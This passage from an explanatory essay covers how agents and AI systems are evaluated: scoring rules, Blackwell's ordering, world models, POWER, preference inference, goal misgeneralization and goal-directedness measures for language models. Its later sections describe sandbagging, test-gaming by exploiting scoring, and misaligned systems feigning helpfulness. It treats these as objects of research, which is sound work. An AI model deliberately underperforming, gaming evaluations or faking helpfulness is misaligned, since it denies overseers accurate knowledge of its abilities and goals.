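Even so, many pairs of tests have no ranking. Suppose half the patients are ill. Test P never gives a false alarm but misses half the cases, while test Q misses no cases but gives a false alarm for half the healthy people. After an alarm from P, the patient is certainly ill, and after no alarm the chance of illness is one in three. After an alarm from Q, the chance of illness is two in three, and after no alarm the patient is certainly healthy.

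Suppose a doctor loses 10 for missing a case and 1 for treating a healthy person. A doctor with P should treat everybody, because even without an alarm, one chance in three of losing 10 is worse than two chances in three of losing 1. This loses an average of 0.5 per patient, and the result of P makes no difference. A doctor with Q should treat only after an alarm and loses an average of 0.25, because a quarter of all patients are healthy people with a false alarm. If the two losses are swapped, the doctor with P should treat only after an alarm and loses 0.25, while the doctor with Q should treat nobody and loses 0.5.

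Blackwell gave a simple way to compare two tests that each have two possible results. Each result leaves the doctor with a probability that the patient is ill. One test is at least as informative as the other exactly when its lower probability is at least as low and its higher probability is at least as high. If half the patients are ill, the blood test leaves a probability of 10 or 90 per cent and the urine test 26 or 74, so the blood test is more informative. P leaves 33 or 100 per cent and Q leaves 0 or 67, so neither is more informative than the other.

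The ordering can settle practical questions where it applies. Blackwell considered a statistician who knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they are unrelated or occur together at one other specified rate. Suppose 10 per cent of people are left-handed and 30 per cent play an instrument. The statistician can sample from the left-handed, the right-handed, the players or the non-players. Sampling the rarest group, the left-handed, is at least as good as any other plan, whatever decision depends on the answer, and sampling only the right-handed is the worst. The players and the non-players can't be ranked against each other.

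With three or more states, the ordering is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a river is equally likely to be low, normal or high. One alarm never sounds when the river is low, sounds half the time when it is normal and always sounds when it is high. Another is almost useless, sounding 49, 50 and 52 per cent of the time. Yet it follows from one of Blackwell's examples that the first alarm is not better for everyone. Suppose someone can take a bet that pays $1 if the river is low or high and costs $2 if it is normal. With the good alarm, the bet has an expected value of zero whether or not the alarm sounds. With the bad one, its expected value is about two-thirds of a cent after the alarm sounds, so a gambler who cares only about this bet should prefer the bad alarm.

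A standard that requires this gambler to agree with every comparison will leave most sources unranked. Blackwell's 1953 paper also introduced weaker comparisons, limited to problems with a given number of actions. These still include the gambler, who has only two possible actions, so excluding him requires a judgement that his bet doesn't matter.

The ordering also requires a list of states chosen in advance. The blood test may be better than the urine test for everyone concerned with this disease and worse for everyone concerned with diabetes. And because the ordering ranks sources of information on the assumption that people use them as well as possible, it doesn't compare two doctors who read the same result.

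### Scores for forecasts

Prediction seems useful for every goal, and some definitions of intelligence rely on it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six definitions and rates predictive ability highly for explanatory power and testability. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another guessed, nobody would have a reason to prefer the guesser. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so comparing them requires a way to score their errors.

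A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The obvious rule, the distance between the forecast and the truth, rewards absurd forecasts. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing a ball from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone who gives each colour a probability of one-third is off by two-thirds for the colour drawn and by one-third for each of the others, a total of 4/3. Someone who gives every colour a probability of zero is off by a total of only 1.

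A proper scoring rule avoids this because forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they really believe. One proper rule, the Brier score, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Another, the log score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

The Brier and log scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose ten events all happen. Forecaster A gave each a probability of 0.68, while forecaster B gave nine of them a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of 0.01. B is better by the Brier rule, with an average penalty of 0.098 compared with 0.102 for A, but A is better by the log rule, with an average penalty of 0.386 compared with 0.461 for B.

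Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected scores like these to decisions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain the result for yes-or-no events. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of the losses of people who use the forecast to decide, each acting when the forecast probability is above their own threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

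In the example with ten events, people who listen to A always act if their threshold is below 0.68, and are right all ten times. If their threshold is higher, they never act and are wrong all ten times. Nearly everyone who listens to B is right nine times, but anyone with a threshold above 0.01 is wrong on the tenth event. So A is better for people with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.68, and B is better for people with thresholds above 0.68.

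The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so 0.01 gets about 25 times as much weight as 0.5. This heavily penalises B's one bad forecast, which hurts people with low thresholds. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent, puts all the weight on the threshold of 0.5 and gives A ten out of ten and B nine. All three scores measure A's and B's performance correctly, but they differ in how much weight they give to different people's decisions.

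The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, complained in 1998 that this makes it "an unforgivable sin" to describe something extremely improbable as having zero probability. He called this an unacceptable value judgement, but a person whose life depends on a parachute might accept it, because wrongly ruling out a failure could kill them.

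The ranking of real forecasters can change in the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. By the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.184) did better than Trinity College Dublin (0.193). By the log score, the Korean forecasts had an infinite average penalty, while Dublin's was 0.587. Dublin's forecasts were better for people with thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean ones were better above 0.50. But the forecasts from America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than the Korean ones at every threshold, so on this record anyone choosing between those two should use the American forecasts, whatever their purpose.

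The blood test has the same kind of advantage. The philosopher Pruss (2025) points out in a blog post that one experiment is at least as good as another by every proper scoring rule exactly when Blackwell's ordering ranks it at least as high. So one predictor can be better than another for all purposes, but only when its advantage is as one-sided as the blood test's advantage over the urine test.

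When neither is better for everyone, a single score can hide that some people are better off with P and others with Q. P and Q are both right 75 per cent of the time. If a doctor uses each to produce a probability of illness, they also have the same average Brier penalty (0.167) and log penalty (0.477). The scores match because all three measures give a threshold of 0.09 the same weight as one of 0.91. But a doctor for whom a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm loses twice as much with P as with Q.

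Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make a similar complaint about medical AI. Accuracy offers "a form of neutrality", but it treats a missed diagnosis and a false alarm as equally serious, which they seldom are. Flores and colleagues propose an adjusted log score that accounts for the relative seriousness of errors and averages performance over the range of disease rates a clinic might plausibly face. This seems better than accuracy, but someone has to choose the range and how serious each error is.

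Accuracy can also miss large differences between forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities, such as 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging them gives 0.55, which is right if only one of them applies and each is equally likely to be that one. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63, which is right if they come from independent evidence and the starting odds were even. If they are the chances of two independent events, either of which would produce the outcome, the answer is 0.86. Accuracy can't distinguish these results because all three are above one half, but someone who acts only on probabilities above 0.7 would act only on the last.

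Levinstein concludes that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions that person expects to face. If you think there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, you may use that belief to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive, or take a bet, and you don't yet know which. You can still work out the loss you should expect from an inaccurate belief, averaged over the decisions you might face. Under some natural assumptions, that average is a proper scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows more generally that a scoring rule is proper exactly when it measures the losses of a decision maker with some utility function. Every proper rule qualifies because announcing a forecast can itself be treated as the decision, with the penalty as the loss.

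Some philosophers think that accuracy is valuable in itself. If they could also show that one scoring rule is the correct measure of accuracy, prediction could be scored without reference to goals. They usually propose the Brier score. But one of their main arguments, that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, works with any strictly proper rule that meets a few other conditions, so it gives no reason to choose the Brier score over the log score. Levinstein doubts that any intuitive idea of accuracy could pick out one rule as right for everyone. That leaves the disagreement over A and B with no answer that doesn't depend on who will use the forecasts.

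A test of prediction also needs a set of questions, and a forecaster who is excellent on rainfall may be poor on auction prices. Chen thinks prediction isn't enough for intelligence, because it doesn't explain how an agent benefits from what it foresees. Chen therefore adds a second ability, "gainability", the ability to benefit from one's predictions. But a benefit must be to somebody and by some standard, so this second part of the definition needs a goal even if the first doesn't.

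### What an agent good at many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, being good at many goals requires good predictions. This is a different question from whether good predictions help with every goal.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another never changes. A tester can ask the agent to reach a certain state now, next or eventually, to reach several in order, or to complete any one of several such sequences. If the allowed failure rate is 10 per cent, the agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to some number *n* of sub-goals. For example, if the best possible agent could achieve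 a goal half the time, this one must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

A tester can use such an agent's choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues call a set of such estimates a world model. For example, suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70 per cent of the time, and the tester doesn't know this figure. The tester asks the robot to push the door ten times and either have it open at most five times or have it open more than five times. The robot can't do both, and its actions show which one it is attempting. A robot that knows how often the door opens will try for more than five. The tester then repeats the test with six, seven and so on in place of five. At six the robot still tries for more. At seven it switches, because the door opens seven times or fewer in about 62 per cent of such runs. The tester can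 infer from this switch that the door opens roughly 70 per cent of the time.

The estimate gets better as the agent gets more reliable and as it can handle longer goals. If the true probability of a transition is *P* and the agent's failure rate is δ, then the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door and a failure rate of 10 per cent, this is about 0.22 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. An agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent on goals with 1,001 sub-goals would give about the same precision, 0.06. So an agent needs an accurate model of its environment to have even modest success at very long tasks.

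Richens and colleagues also tried this on a small computer-generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to get more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to any of them. The tester's estimates were still good on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

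The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To do as well as possible at opening a lock in one try, a robot only needs to know which of two keys is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the keys work 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 3 and 2 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at every goal of this kind, its choices don't limit what any single probability might be. An agent that knows hardly anything about its environment could therefore score highly on a test of one-step tasks.

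This theorem is probably the best argument for a core of competence that many goals share. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, but an agent that is good at these must have the information needed, in principle, to pursue any well-defined goal in the same environment. Two testers who cared about different tasks in a warehouse would find the same facts about its doors in any robot that was good at enough tasks there. Those facts would also be true. Older theorems describe an agent as maximising its expected utility according to its own beliefs, but they don't guarantee that those beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues note that someone might assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random and knows nothing about the world.

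The shared core is narrower than competence in general, though. The theorem shows that a tester could extract the information from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent could extract it or would use it to plan for a new kind of goal. An agent may also know its environment well and still fail at long tasks because it plans badly, so comparing only what agents know would miss differences in how well they plan.

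The agent's knowledge is also limited to one environment, which it can see completely and which doesn't change. Richens and colleagues don't know what an agent would have to learn if part of its environment were hidden, as it is for a doctor or a negotiator. Even in a visible environment, an agent can be good at every goal without knowing which of two things causes the other. Suppose the street lights and a neon sign always come on together, and the robot needs to predict only what it will see next. It doesn't need to know which one switches on the other until somebody disconnects the sign. To adapt to changes like that, an agent needs causal knowledge that it could do without in a fixed world, even if it had many goals there.

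A tester comparing two agents by their world models would face the same difficulty as with P and Q. If one robot has better estimates everywhere, it has the better model, whatever the testers want. But if one knows more about the doors and the other more about the lifts, the testers must decide how much errors about each matter. Rare events make this harder. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, a failure rate of 10 per cent and an *n* of 101, the error can be nearly five times the probability. A robot may be very good at nearly everything in the warehouse and have no idea that a certain shelf occasionally collapses, and how much that gap matters depends on whether anyone stands under the shelf.

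The tester also has to give the agent its goals, and the theorem applies only if the agent pursues them. If a robot ignored the tester's either-or question and went to charge its battery, the tester would learn nothing about the door.

### Keeping options open

Another approach is to measure the situation an agent is in. Money, keys and good health are useful for a great many purposes, so one might say that somebody is in a strong position without knowing what they want. Alexander Turner and colleagues call their measure of this for reinforcement learning POWER. It takes a probability distribution over possible reward functions, finds the highest value an agent could attain from a given state under each of them, and averages the results.

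Suppose one robot is in a hallway and can go to the kitchen or the study and stay there. Another robot is in a corridor that leads only to a greenhouse. Each room has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The hallway has more POWER because the robot there can go to the better of its two rooms, which is worth 0.67 on average, while the robot in the corridor can only go to the greenhouse, which is worth 0.5 on average.

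If the hallway also led to the greenhouse, and the trip took no longer, it would be at least as good as the corridor for every possible reward, and therefore for every distribution. This resembles Blackwell's ordering, since someone with more options can always ignore some of them. But the hallway doesn't lead to the greenhouse, so the comparison depends on the distribution. If the greenhouse has an average reward of 0.9 because most people who own such robots want them to water plants, the corridor has more POWER. Using Turner and colleagues' measure doesn't require choosing a single goal, but it does require choosing how likely each goal is, as with the weights in universal intelligence.

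The result also depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose the greenhouse has three plant beds, and a more detailed description of the same building treats standing at each bed as a different state with its own random reward. The robot in the corridor can then go to the best of the three, which is worth 0.75 on average, so the corridor has more POWER than the hallway. To avoid this, we would need a reason to say that the difference between two plant beds matters less than the difference between a kitchen and a study, and such reasons usually come from what people do in those places.

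POWER also assumes that the agent will pursue whatever reward it has perfectly, so a clever robot and a stupid one in the same hallway have the same POWER. If we replaced the best attainable value with the value a particular robot would actually attain, the average would reflect that robot's competence, but it would then be a weighted average of results like the one Legg and Hutter propose.

Empowerment is a related measure that uses no rewards. Roughly, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the agent can choose among within some number of steps. The theatre's lighting operator, with ten switches, has 10 bits of empowerment. When outcomes are partly random, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about what happens next, so futures the agent can't reliably choose between don't count in full.

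Someone still has to decide which futures count as different. With eight of the ten lights behind a curtain, the operator has 10 bits if we count every setting, as an electrician would, but only 2 if we count the settings the audience can tell apart. A surgeon who can only choose whether to operate has one bit, but most people would find her choice more important than the operator's. Empowerment gives equal weight to every distinguishable future, including futures nobody cares about.

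Empowerment also depends on the number of steps over which it is measured. A prisoner whose cell opens tomorrow has little empowerment over the next hour and a great deal over the next week. People planning for the hour would rank him below a free man who goes to jail tomorrow, while people planning for the week would rank him above.

The measure can also hide the kind of disagreement that came up with the medical tests. A light switch that works only half the time when pressed, with a light that never comes on by itself, gives about 0.32 bits. So does a switch that always works when pressed, but whose light also comes on half the time when nobody presses it. A photographer developing film in a darkroom would prefer the first switch, while a nurse who needs to find a vein would prefer the second.

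## Telling inability from a different goal

A low score on a test can mean that the agent could not do the task or that it was trying to do something else. When Maia loses at chess, its makers can explain that they built it to predict human moves rather than to win. The goals of people and of most trained neural networks are not written down, so a tester has to infer them from behaviour.

### Wants and blunders

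Suppose a man says he wants to lose weight but buys a doughnut every morning. He may like doughnuts more than he admits and be getting what he wants, or he may want to lose weight and be bad at resisting doughnuts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe such cases by splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward and the planner from them.

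Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer every advantage by assuming that it already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Many pairs of planner and reward still fit. Three of them are absurd but fit perfectly:

- A perfect planner. The man gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. He has never made a mistake in his life.
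- A contrary planner. He gets −1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- An indifferent planner. Every outcome has a reward of 0, and he buys doughnuts without wanting anything.

Observers of a perfectly rational agent face milder problems. They cannot tell a reward from a rescaled version of it, but rescaling doesn't change what the agent prefers. If they can't tell which of two rewards it is pursuing, they can put it in a new situation where the two call for different actions. This doesn't work for the man with the doughnut, because the absurd pairs match his behaviour in every situation an observer could put him in.

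Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that is meant to help a person but knows only how he behaves. Whatever the assistant does, the person might have a reward function under which its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could produce under any reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do when they weight environments. Suppose the shortest description of the man's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Applying a planner to a reward reproduces the behaviour, and the instructions for doing so might take 50 bits. So any pair that fits must take at least 9,950 bits, or it would give a description of the behaviour shorter than the shortest one. The absurd pairs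 consist of the behaviour and a line or two of code, perhaps 10,100 bits in all, so no pair that fits can be more than about 150 bits shorter.

A sensible account of the man is probably longer, because it has to specify which doughnuts were mistakes and how bad each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that his behaviour alone doesn't determine this. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those shoppers would have to give the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible accounts are longer as a conjecture.

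Their other result doesn't need the conjecture. If somebody found the right planner and the right reward, reversing the sign of both would describe a man who wants the opposite of everything he really wants, but plans so badly that he acts in exactly the same way. He would buy the same doughnuts, and the description would be only slightly longer. We therefore can't use a preference for short descriptions even to determine whether he wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

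As with universal intelligence, all of this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single symbol, but the designer would need to know the sensible account first. Penalizing running time as well as length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs either. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could treat the man as a perfect planner in some situations and an indifferent one in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

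Selecting a pair requires an assumption about how what people want relates to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they cannot be derived from observation. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that people choose rationally, and so would conclude that the man loves doughnuts. Much work in machine learning assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. This assumption handles occasional slips, but it copes badly with a weakness that recurs most mornings, because someone who gives in nine days out of ten will look as if he strongly prefers doughnuts. One could also assume that what people say about their goals is evidence of what they want, or that they make fewer mistakes when they have time to think. Most of us do assume such things, which is presumably why we often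 agree about which of our friends' choices were foolish. But the agreement is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Looking inside the agent might help. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Only a hand containing the other two tens would beat her, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. This is good play if she wants money and goes by the odds, but also if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it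 is below. But we would have to trust that the parts of the program did what their names suggested, and the parts of a brain or a neural network don't come with names.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear case in a neural network trained to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent earned 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else. In tests with the coin in random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

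The agent was now much worse if judged by collecting coins, but as good as ever if judged by reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralization", since the agent kept its skills and appeared to use them for something other than what it was trained for. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

Langosco and colleagues could not be sure whether the agent was heading for the right or for a tall wall, so they let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The network also had a second learned part, the critic, which estimated how good each situation was and had guided the agent's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic therefore rated the wall highly, while the part that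 chose the agent's actions moved it through the wall. Such a system may not have a single goal.

In a related test, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and the testers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the testers meant the agent to seek the shape rather than the colour. The training reward fitted both goals, so it doesn't determine whether the choice was a mistake.

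Langosco and colleagues also tried to define the difference between a wrong goal and a lack of skill mathematically. They compared two explanations of a path through a grid, one in which an agent was trying to reach a particular square and one in which a "device" was following a fixed rule with no goal. When the path led reliably to the place where the goal had been during training, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had made it. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck after starting elsewhere. These are the right answers, but the calculation included only goals of the form "reach this square", so a policy that patrolled the grid on purpose might well have looked like a device. Langosco and colleagues accept that it is generally hard to draw up a useful list of goals with a probability for each, and that the calculation quickly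 becomes impractical in bigger environments.

Their experiment improves on the doughnut case in one respect. Moving the coin distinguished two goals that had looked identical throughout training, assuming only that an agent so good at jumping wasn't trying to fail. But the testers could distinguish only the goals they had thought of.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure. Suppose a mouse smells cheese to its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and allows for its unreliability, gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability they gave to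 the mouse's actual move averages −0.50. Someone who makes no assumption about its goals gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The method covers every level of success that an agent with the supposed goal could have. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds no further assumptions. Of these behaviours, it keeps the one that best predicts what the agent does. Changing the units of the goal does not change the score. An agent always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

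This score doesn't measure success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a fixed aversion to cheese predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a score could be given a minus sign, as Alexander and Hutter do for agents that are skilled at failing, but they omit the sign for simplicity. Equally competent agents can also get different scores, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. In one experiment, agents crossed a windy grid beside a cliff, each behaving as well as possible for its reward. The score for pursuing that reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four.

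When MacDermott and colleagues let a neural network search for the goal that best predicted each agent, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. With the bigger targets, the agents always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained their behavior better. An observer using this method would conclude that the agents wanted those particular squares, although nobody had rewarded them for reaching those squares specifically.

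The tester has to decide which outcomes the goal may concern. If these include the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably gets the top score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. This is the same problem as the perfect planner, and it is related to the tailored orderings that make any outcome look optimized. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by excluding the agent's actions, and remark that measuring a language model's directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

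The score also depends on how finely the tester describes the choices. A mouse that always picks the one exit out of four that leads to cheese scores 1.39. If the tester records only whether the mouse went towards the cheese, the same behaviour scores 0.69.

The score can't separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week's outcomes only through tomorrow's, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's outcomes as towards next week's. Someone watching for a system with long-range plans therefore needn't wait a week for evidence. But a system that wants money only to buy cheese may look as though money is its goal.

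*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its counterexamples seem weak. In one, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it, and any mouse counts as pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives such a mouse a score of 0, as one would want. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all mice are equally directed at the missing cheese. That is true, but a score of 0 only means that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal.

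The same behavior can fit several goals. A mouse that goes for cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player who wins may have wanted only to win, or to win by a margin. A tester can move the cheese or swap it for something else, but each test distinguishes between only some of the possible goals.

They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams can't represent this because they assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. Methods from game theory can, but they need further assumptions about what each mouse knows about the other, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This may be the most serious objection for a system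 that deals with people or other systems, because a deliberate feint can look the same as a mistake.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would largely agree, since they describe their own score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But once the tester has chosen the variables, the score is as objective as any other calculation.

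### What it could do if it tried

A tester could ask what a system would achieve if it tried to do the task, instead of guessing at its goals, as the account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* suggests. On this account, the CoinRun agent's failure to collect coins doesn't show that it couldn't collect them, because it ran past them rather than trying for them and missing.

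To find out what an agent could do, we have to get it to try. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some levels, and 2 per cent of levels was enough to make them much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But these were different agents, so the results leave open what the original could have done with a different aim. *CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to testing the original agent. Its agent trained on the usual levels with the coin on the right, then continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, with no information there about rewards, and went for the coin. But it learned something in between, so its success doesn't show that it could have done this before.

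Refusals raise the same difficulty. A model that declines all of a hundred requests to explain how to pick a lock gets a plain score of zero. On the conditional account, declining isn't an attempt, so the zero isn't evidence of what the model knows. Testers can reword the request, or train the model to comply. If it then gives good instructions, and the training contained none, it had the capability. If it still fails, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability, because there may be some other wording they haven't tried. Testers also need to check that a success is real, because some systems pass a test by exploiting its scoring without doing the task.

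A system that underperforms on purpose is harder to deal with than one that refuses, because it appears to be trying. On a test of twenty questions with four answers each, someone who guesses will get every question wrong only about once in 300 attempts, so a score of zero suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Someone more careful could get five right, the average score from guessing, and look like a person who knows nothing. When a model underperforms on purpose, researchers call it sandbagging. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with the wrong goals may still look helpful because looking helpful serves those goals, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve. The paper also cautions that the evidence for deliberate scheming is so far limited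 and often anecdotal.

### Comparing a system with its own skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model uses. They first test the separate skills that a task needs, then calculate how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task if it used them fully. The model's goal-directedness is its actual improvement over random performance divided by the calculated improvement. A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

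In one task the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. If the blocks are 10, 9 and 6 centimetres high, the three possible towers are 19, 16 and 15 centimetres high, and random choice averages 16.7. Suppose a model measures well enough to find the best pair nine times in ten and would otherwise build the 16-centimetre tower, for an average of 18.7. If it finds the best pair only six times in ten, it averages 17.8 and its goal-directedness is about 0.56. A model that measures badly could still score 1 by doing as well as its poor measurements allow.

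Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025, on tasks with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent, so averaging several readings gave a better estimate. With one reading each, a block of 9.5 centimetres will look shorter than one of 9 about 35 per cent of the time, but with the average of ten readings each, this falls to about 11 per cent. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while the environment changed some of the model's actions at random and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia, and to do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

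Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Even the most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to perform slightly below their ability on the tasks that involved measuring, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

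These scores depended on more than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was their whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also largely matched how many readings they took in a pure measuring task and, apart from the Gemini models, how persistently they rebuilt a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. This suggests that a model's willingness to use its skills is a fairly stable trait, at least on tasks with blocks.

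The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when left to manage the whole task. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its skills allowed. So even an explicit request to try may not make a model try as hard as it can, and testers who rely on such requests are likely to underestimate what it can do.

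The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks, or at least more of one than on the large task. Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid assumptions of this kind. Everitt and colleagues argue that theirs is plausible and that the results would have looked different if it were badly wrong. The assumption would fail for a model that underperformed everywhere. If the model in the example had measured just as carelessly when measuring was its only task, the calculation would have predicted 17.8 for the towers too, and the model would have scored a perfect 1 for goal-directedness.

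A low score also doesn't show whether the model held back effort to serve another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops after one reading may not be trying hard to build the tower, or it may be trying to keep its answer short. For a user who pays by the word, a model that aims to be brief could be the better one.

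### Consistency without a goal

One might try to judge an agent's preferences by whether they fit together, without asking what they are. In the standard theory, they fit together if they meet four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two options.
- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- If it prefers a quick settlement to a slow one and a slow one to a trial, some gamble between the quick settlement and the trial is exactly as good to it as the slow settlement.
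- If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem from 2023 that extends this to rewards collected over time. A reward that depends only on the present situation can represent an agent's preferences among policies if and only if those preferences meet the four conditions and a fifth. Roughly, the fifth requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor.

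Having inconsistent preferences can be a fault whatever the agent wants. If somebody prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a dealer can charge them a small fee for each swap to an item they prefer, until they have the item they started with and less money. This seems to be the closest one can get to criticising an agent without mentioning its goal, though it assumes that the agent would rather keep the money.

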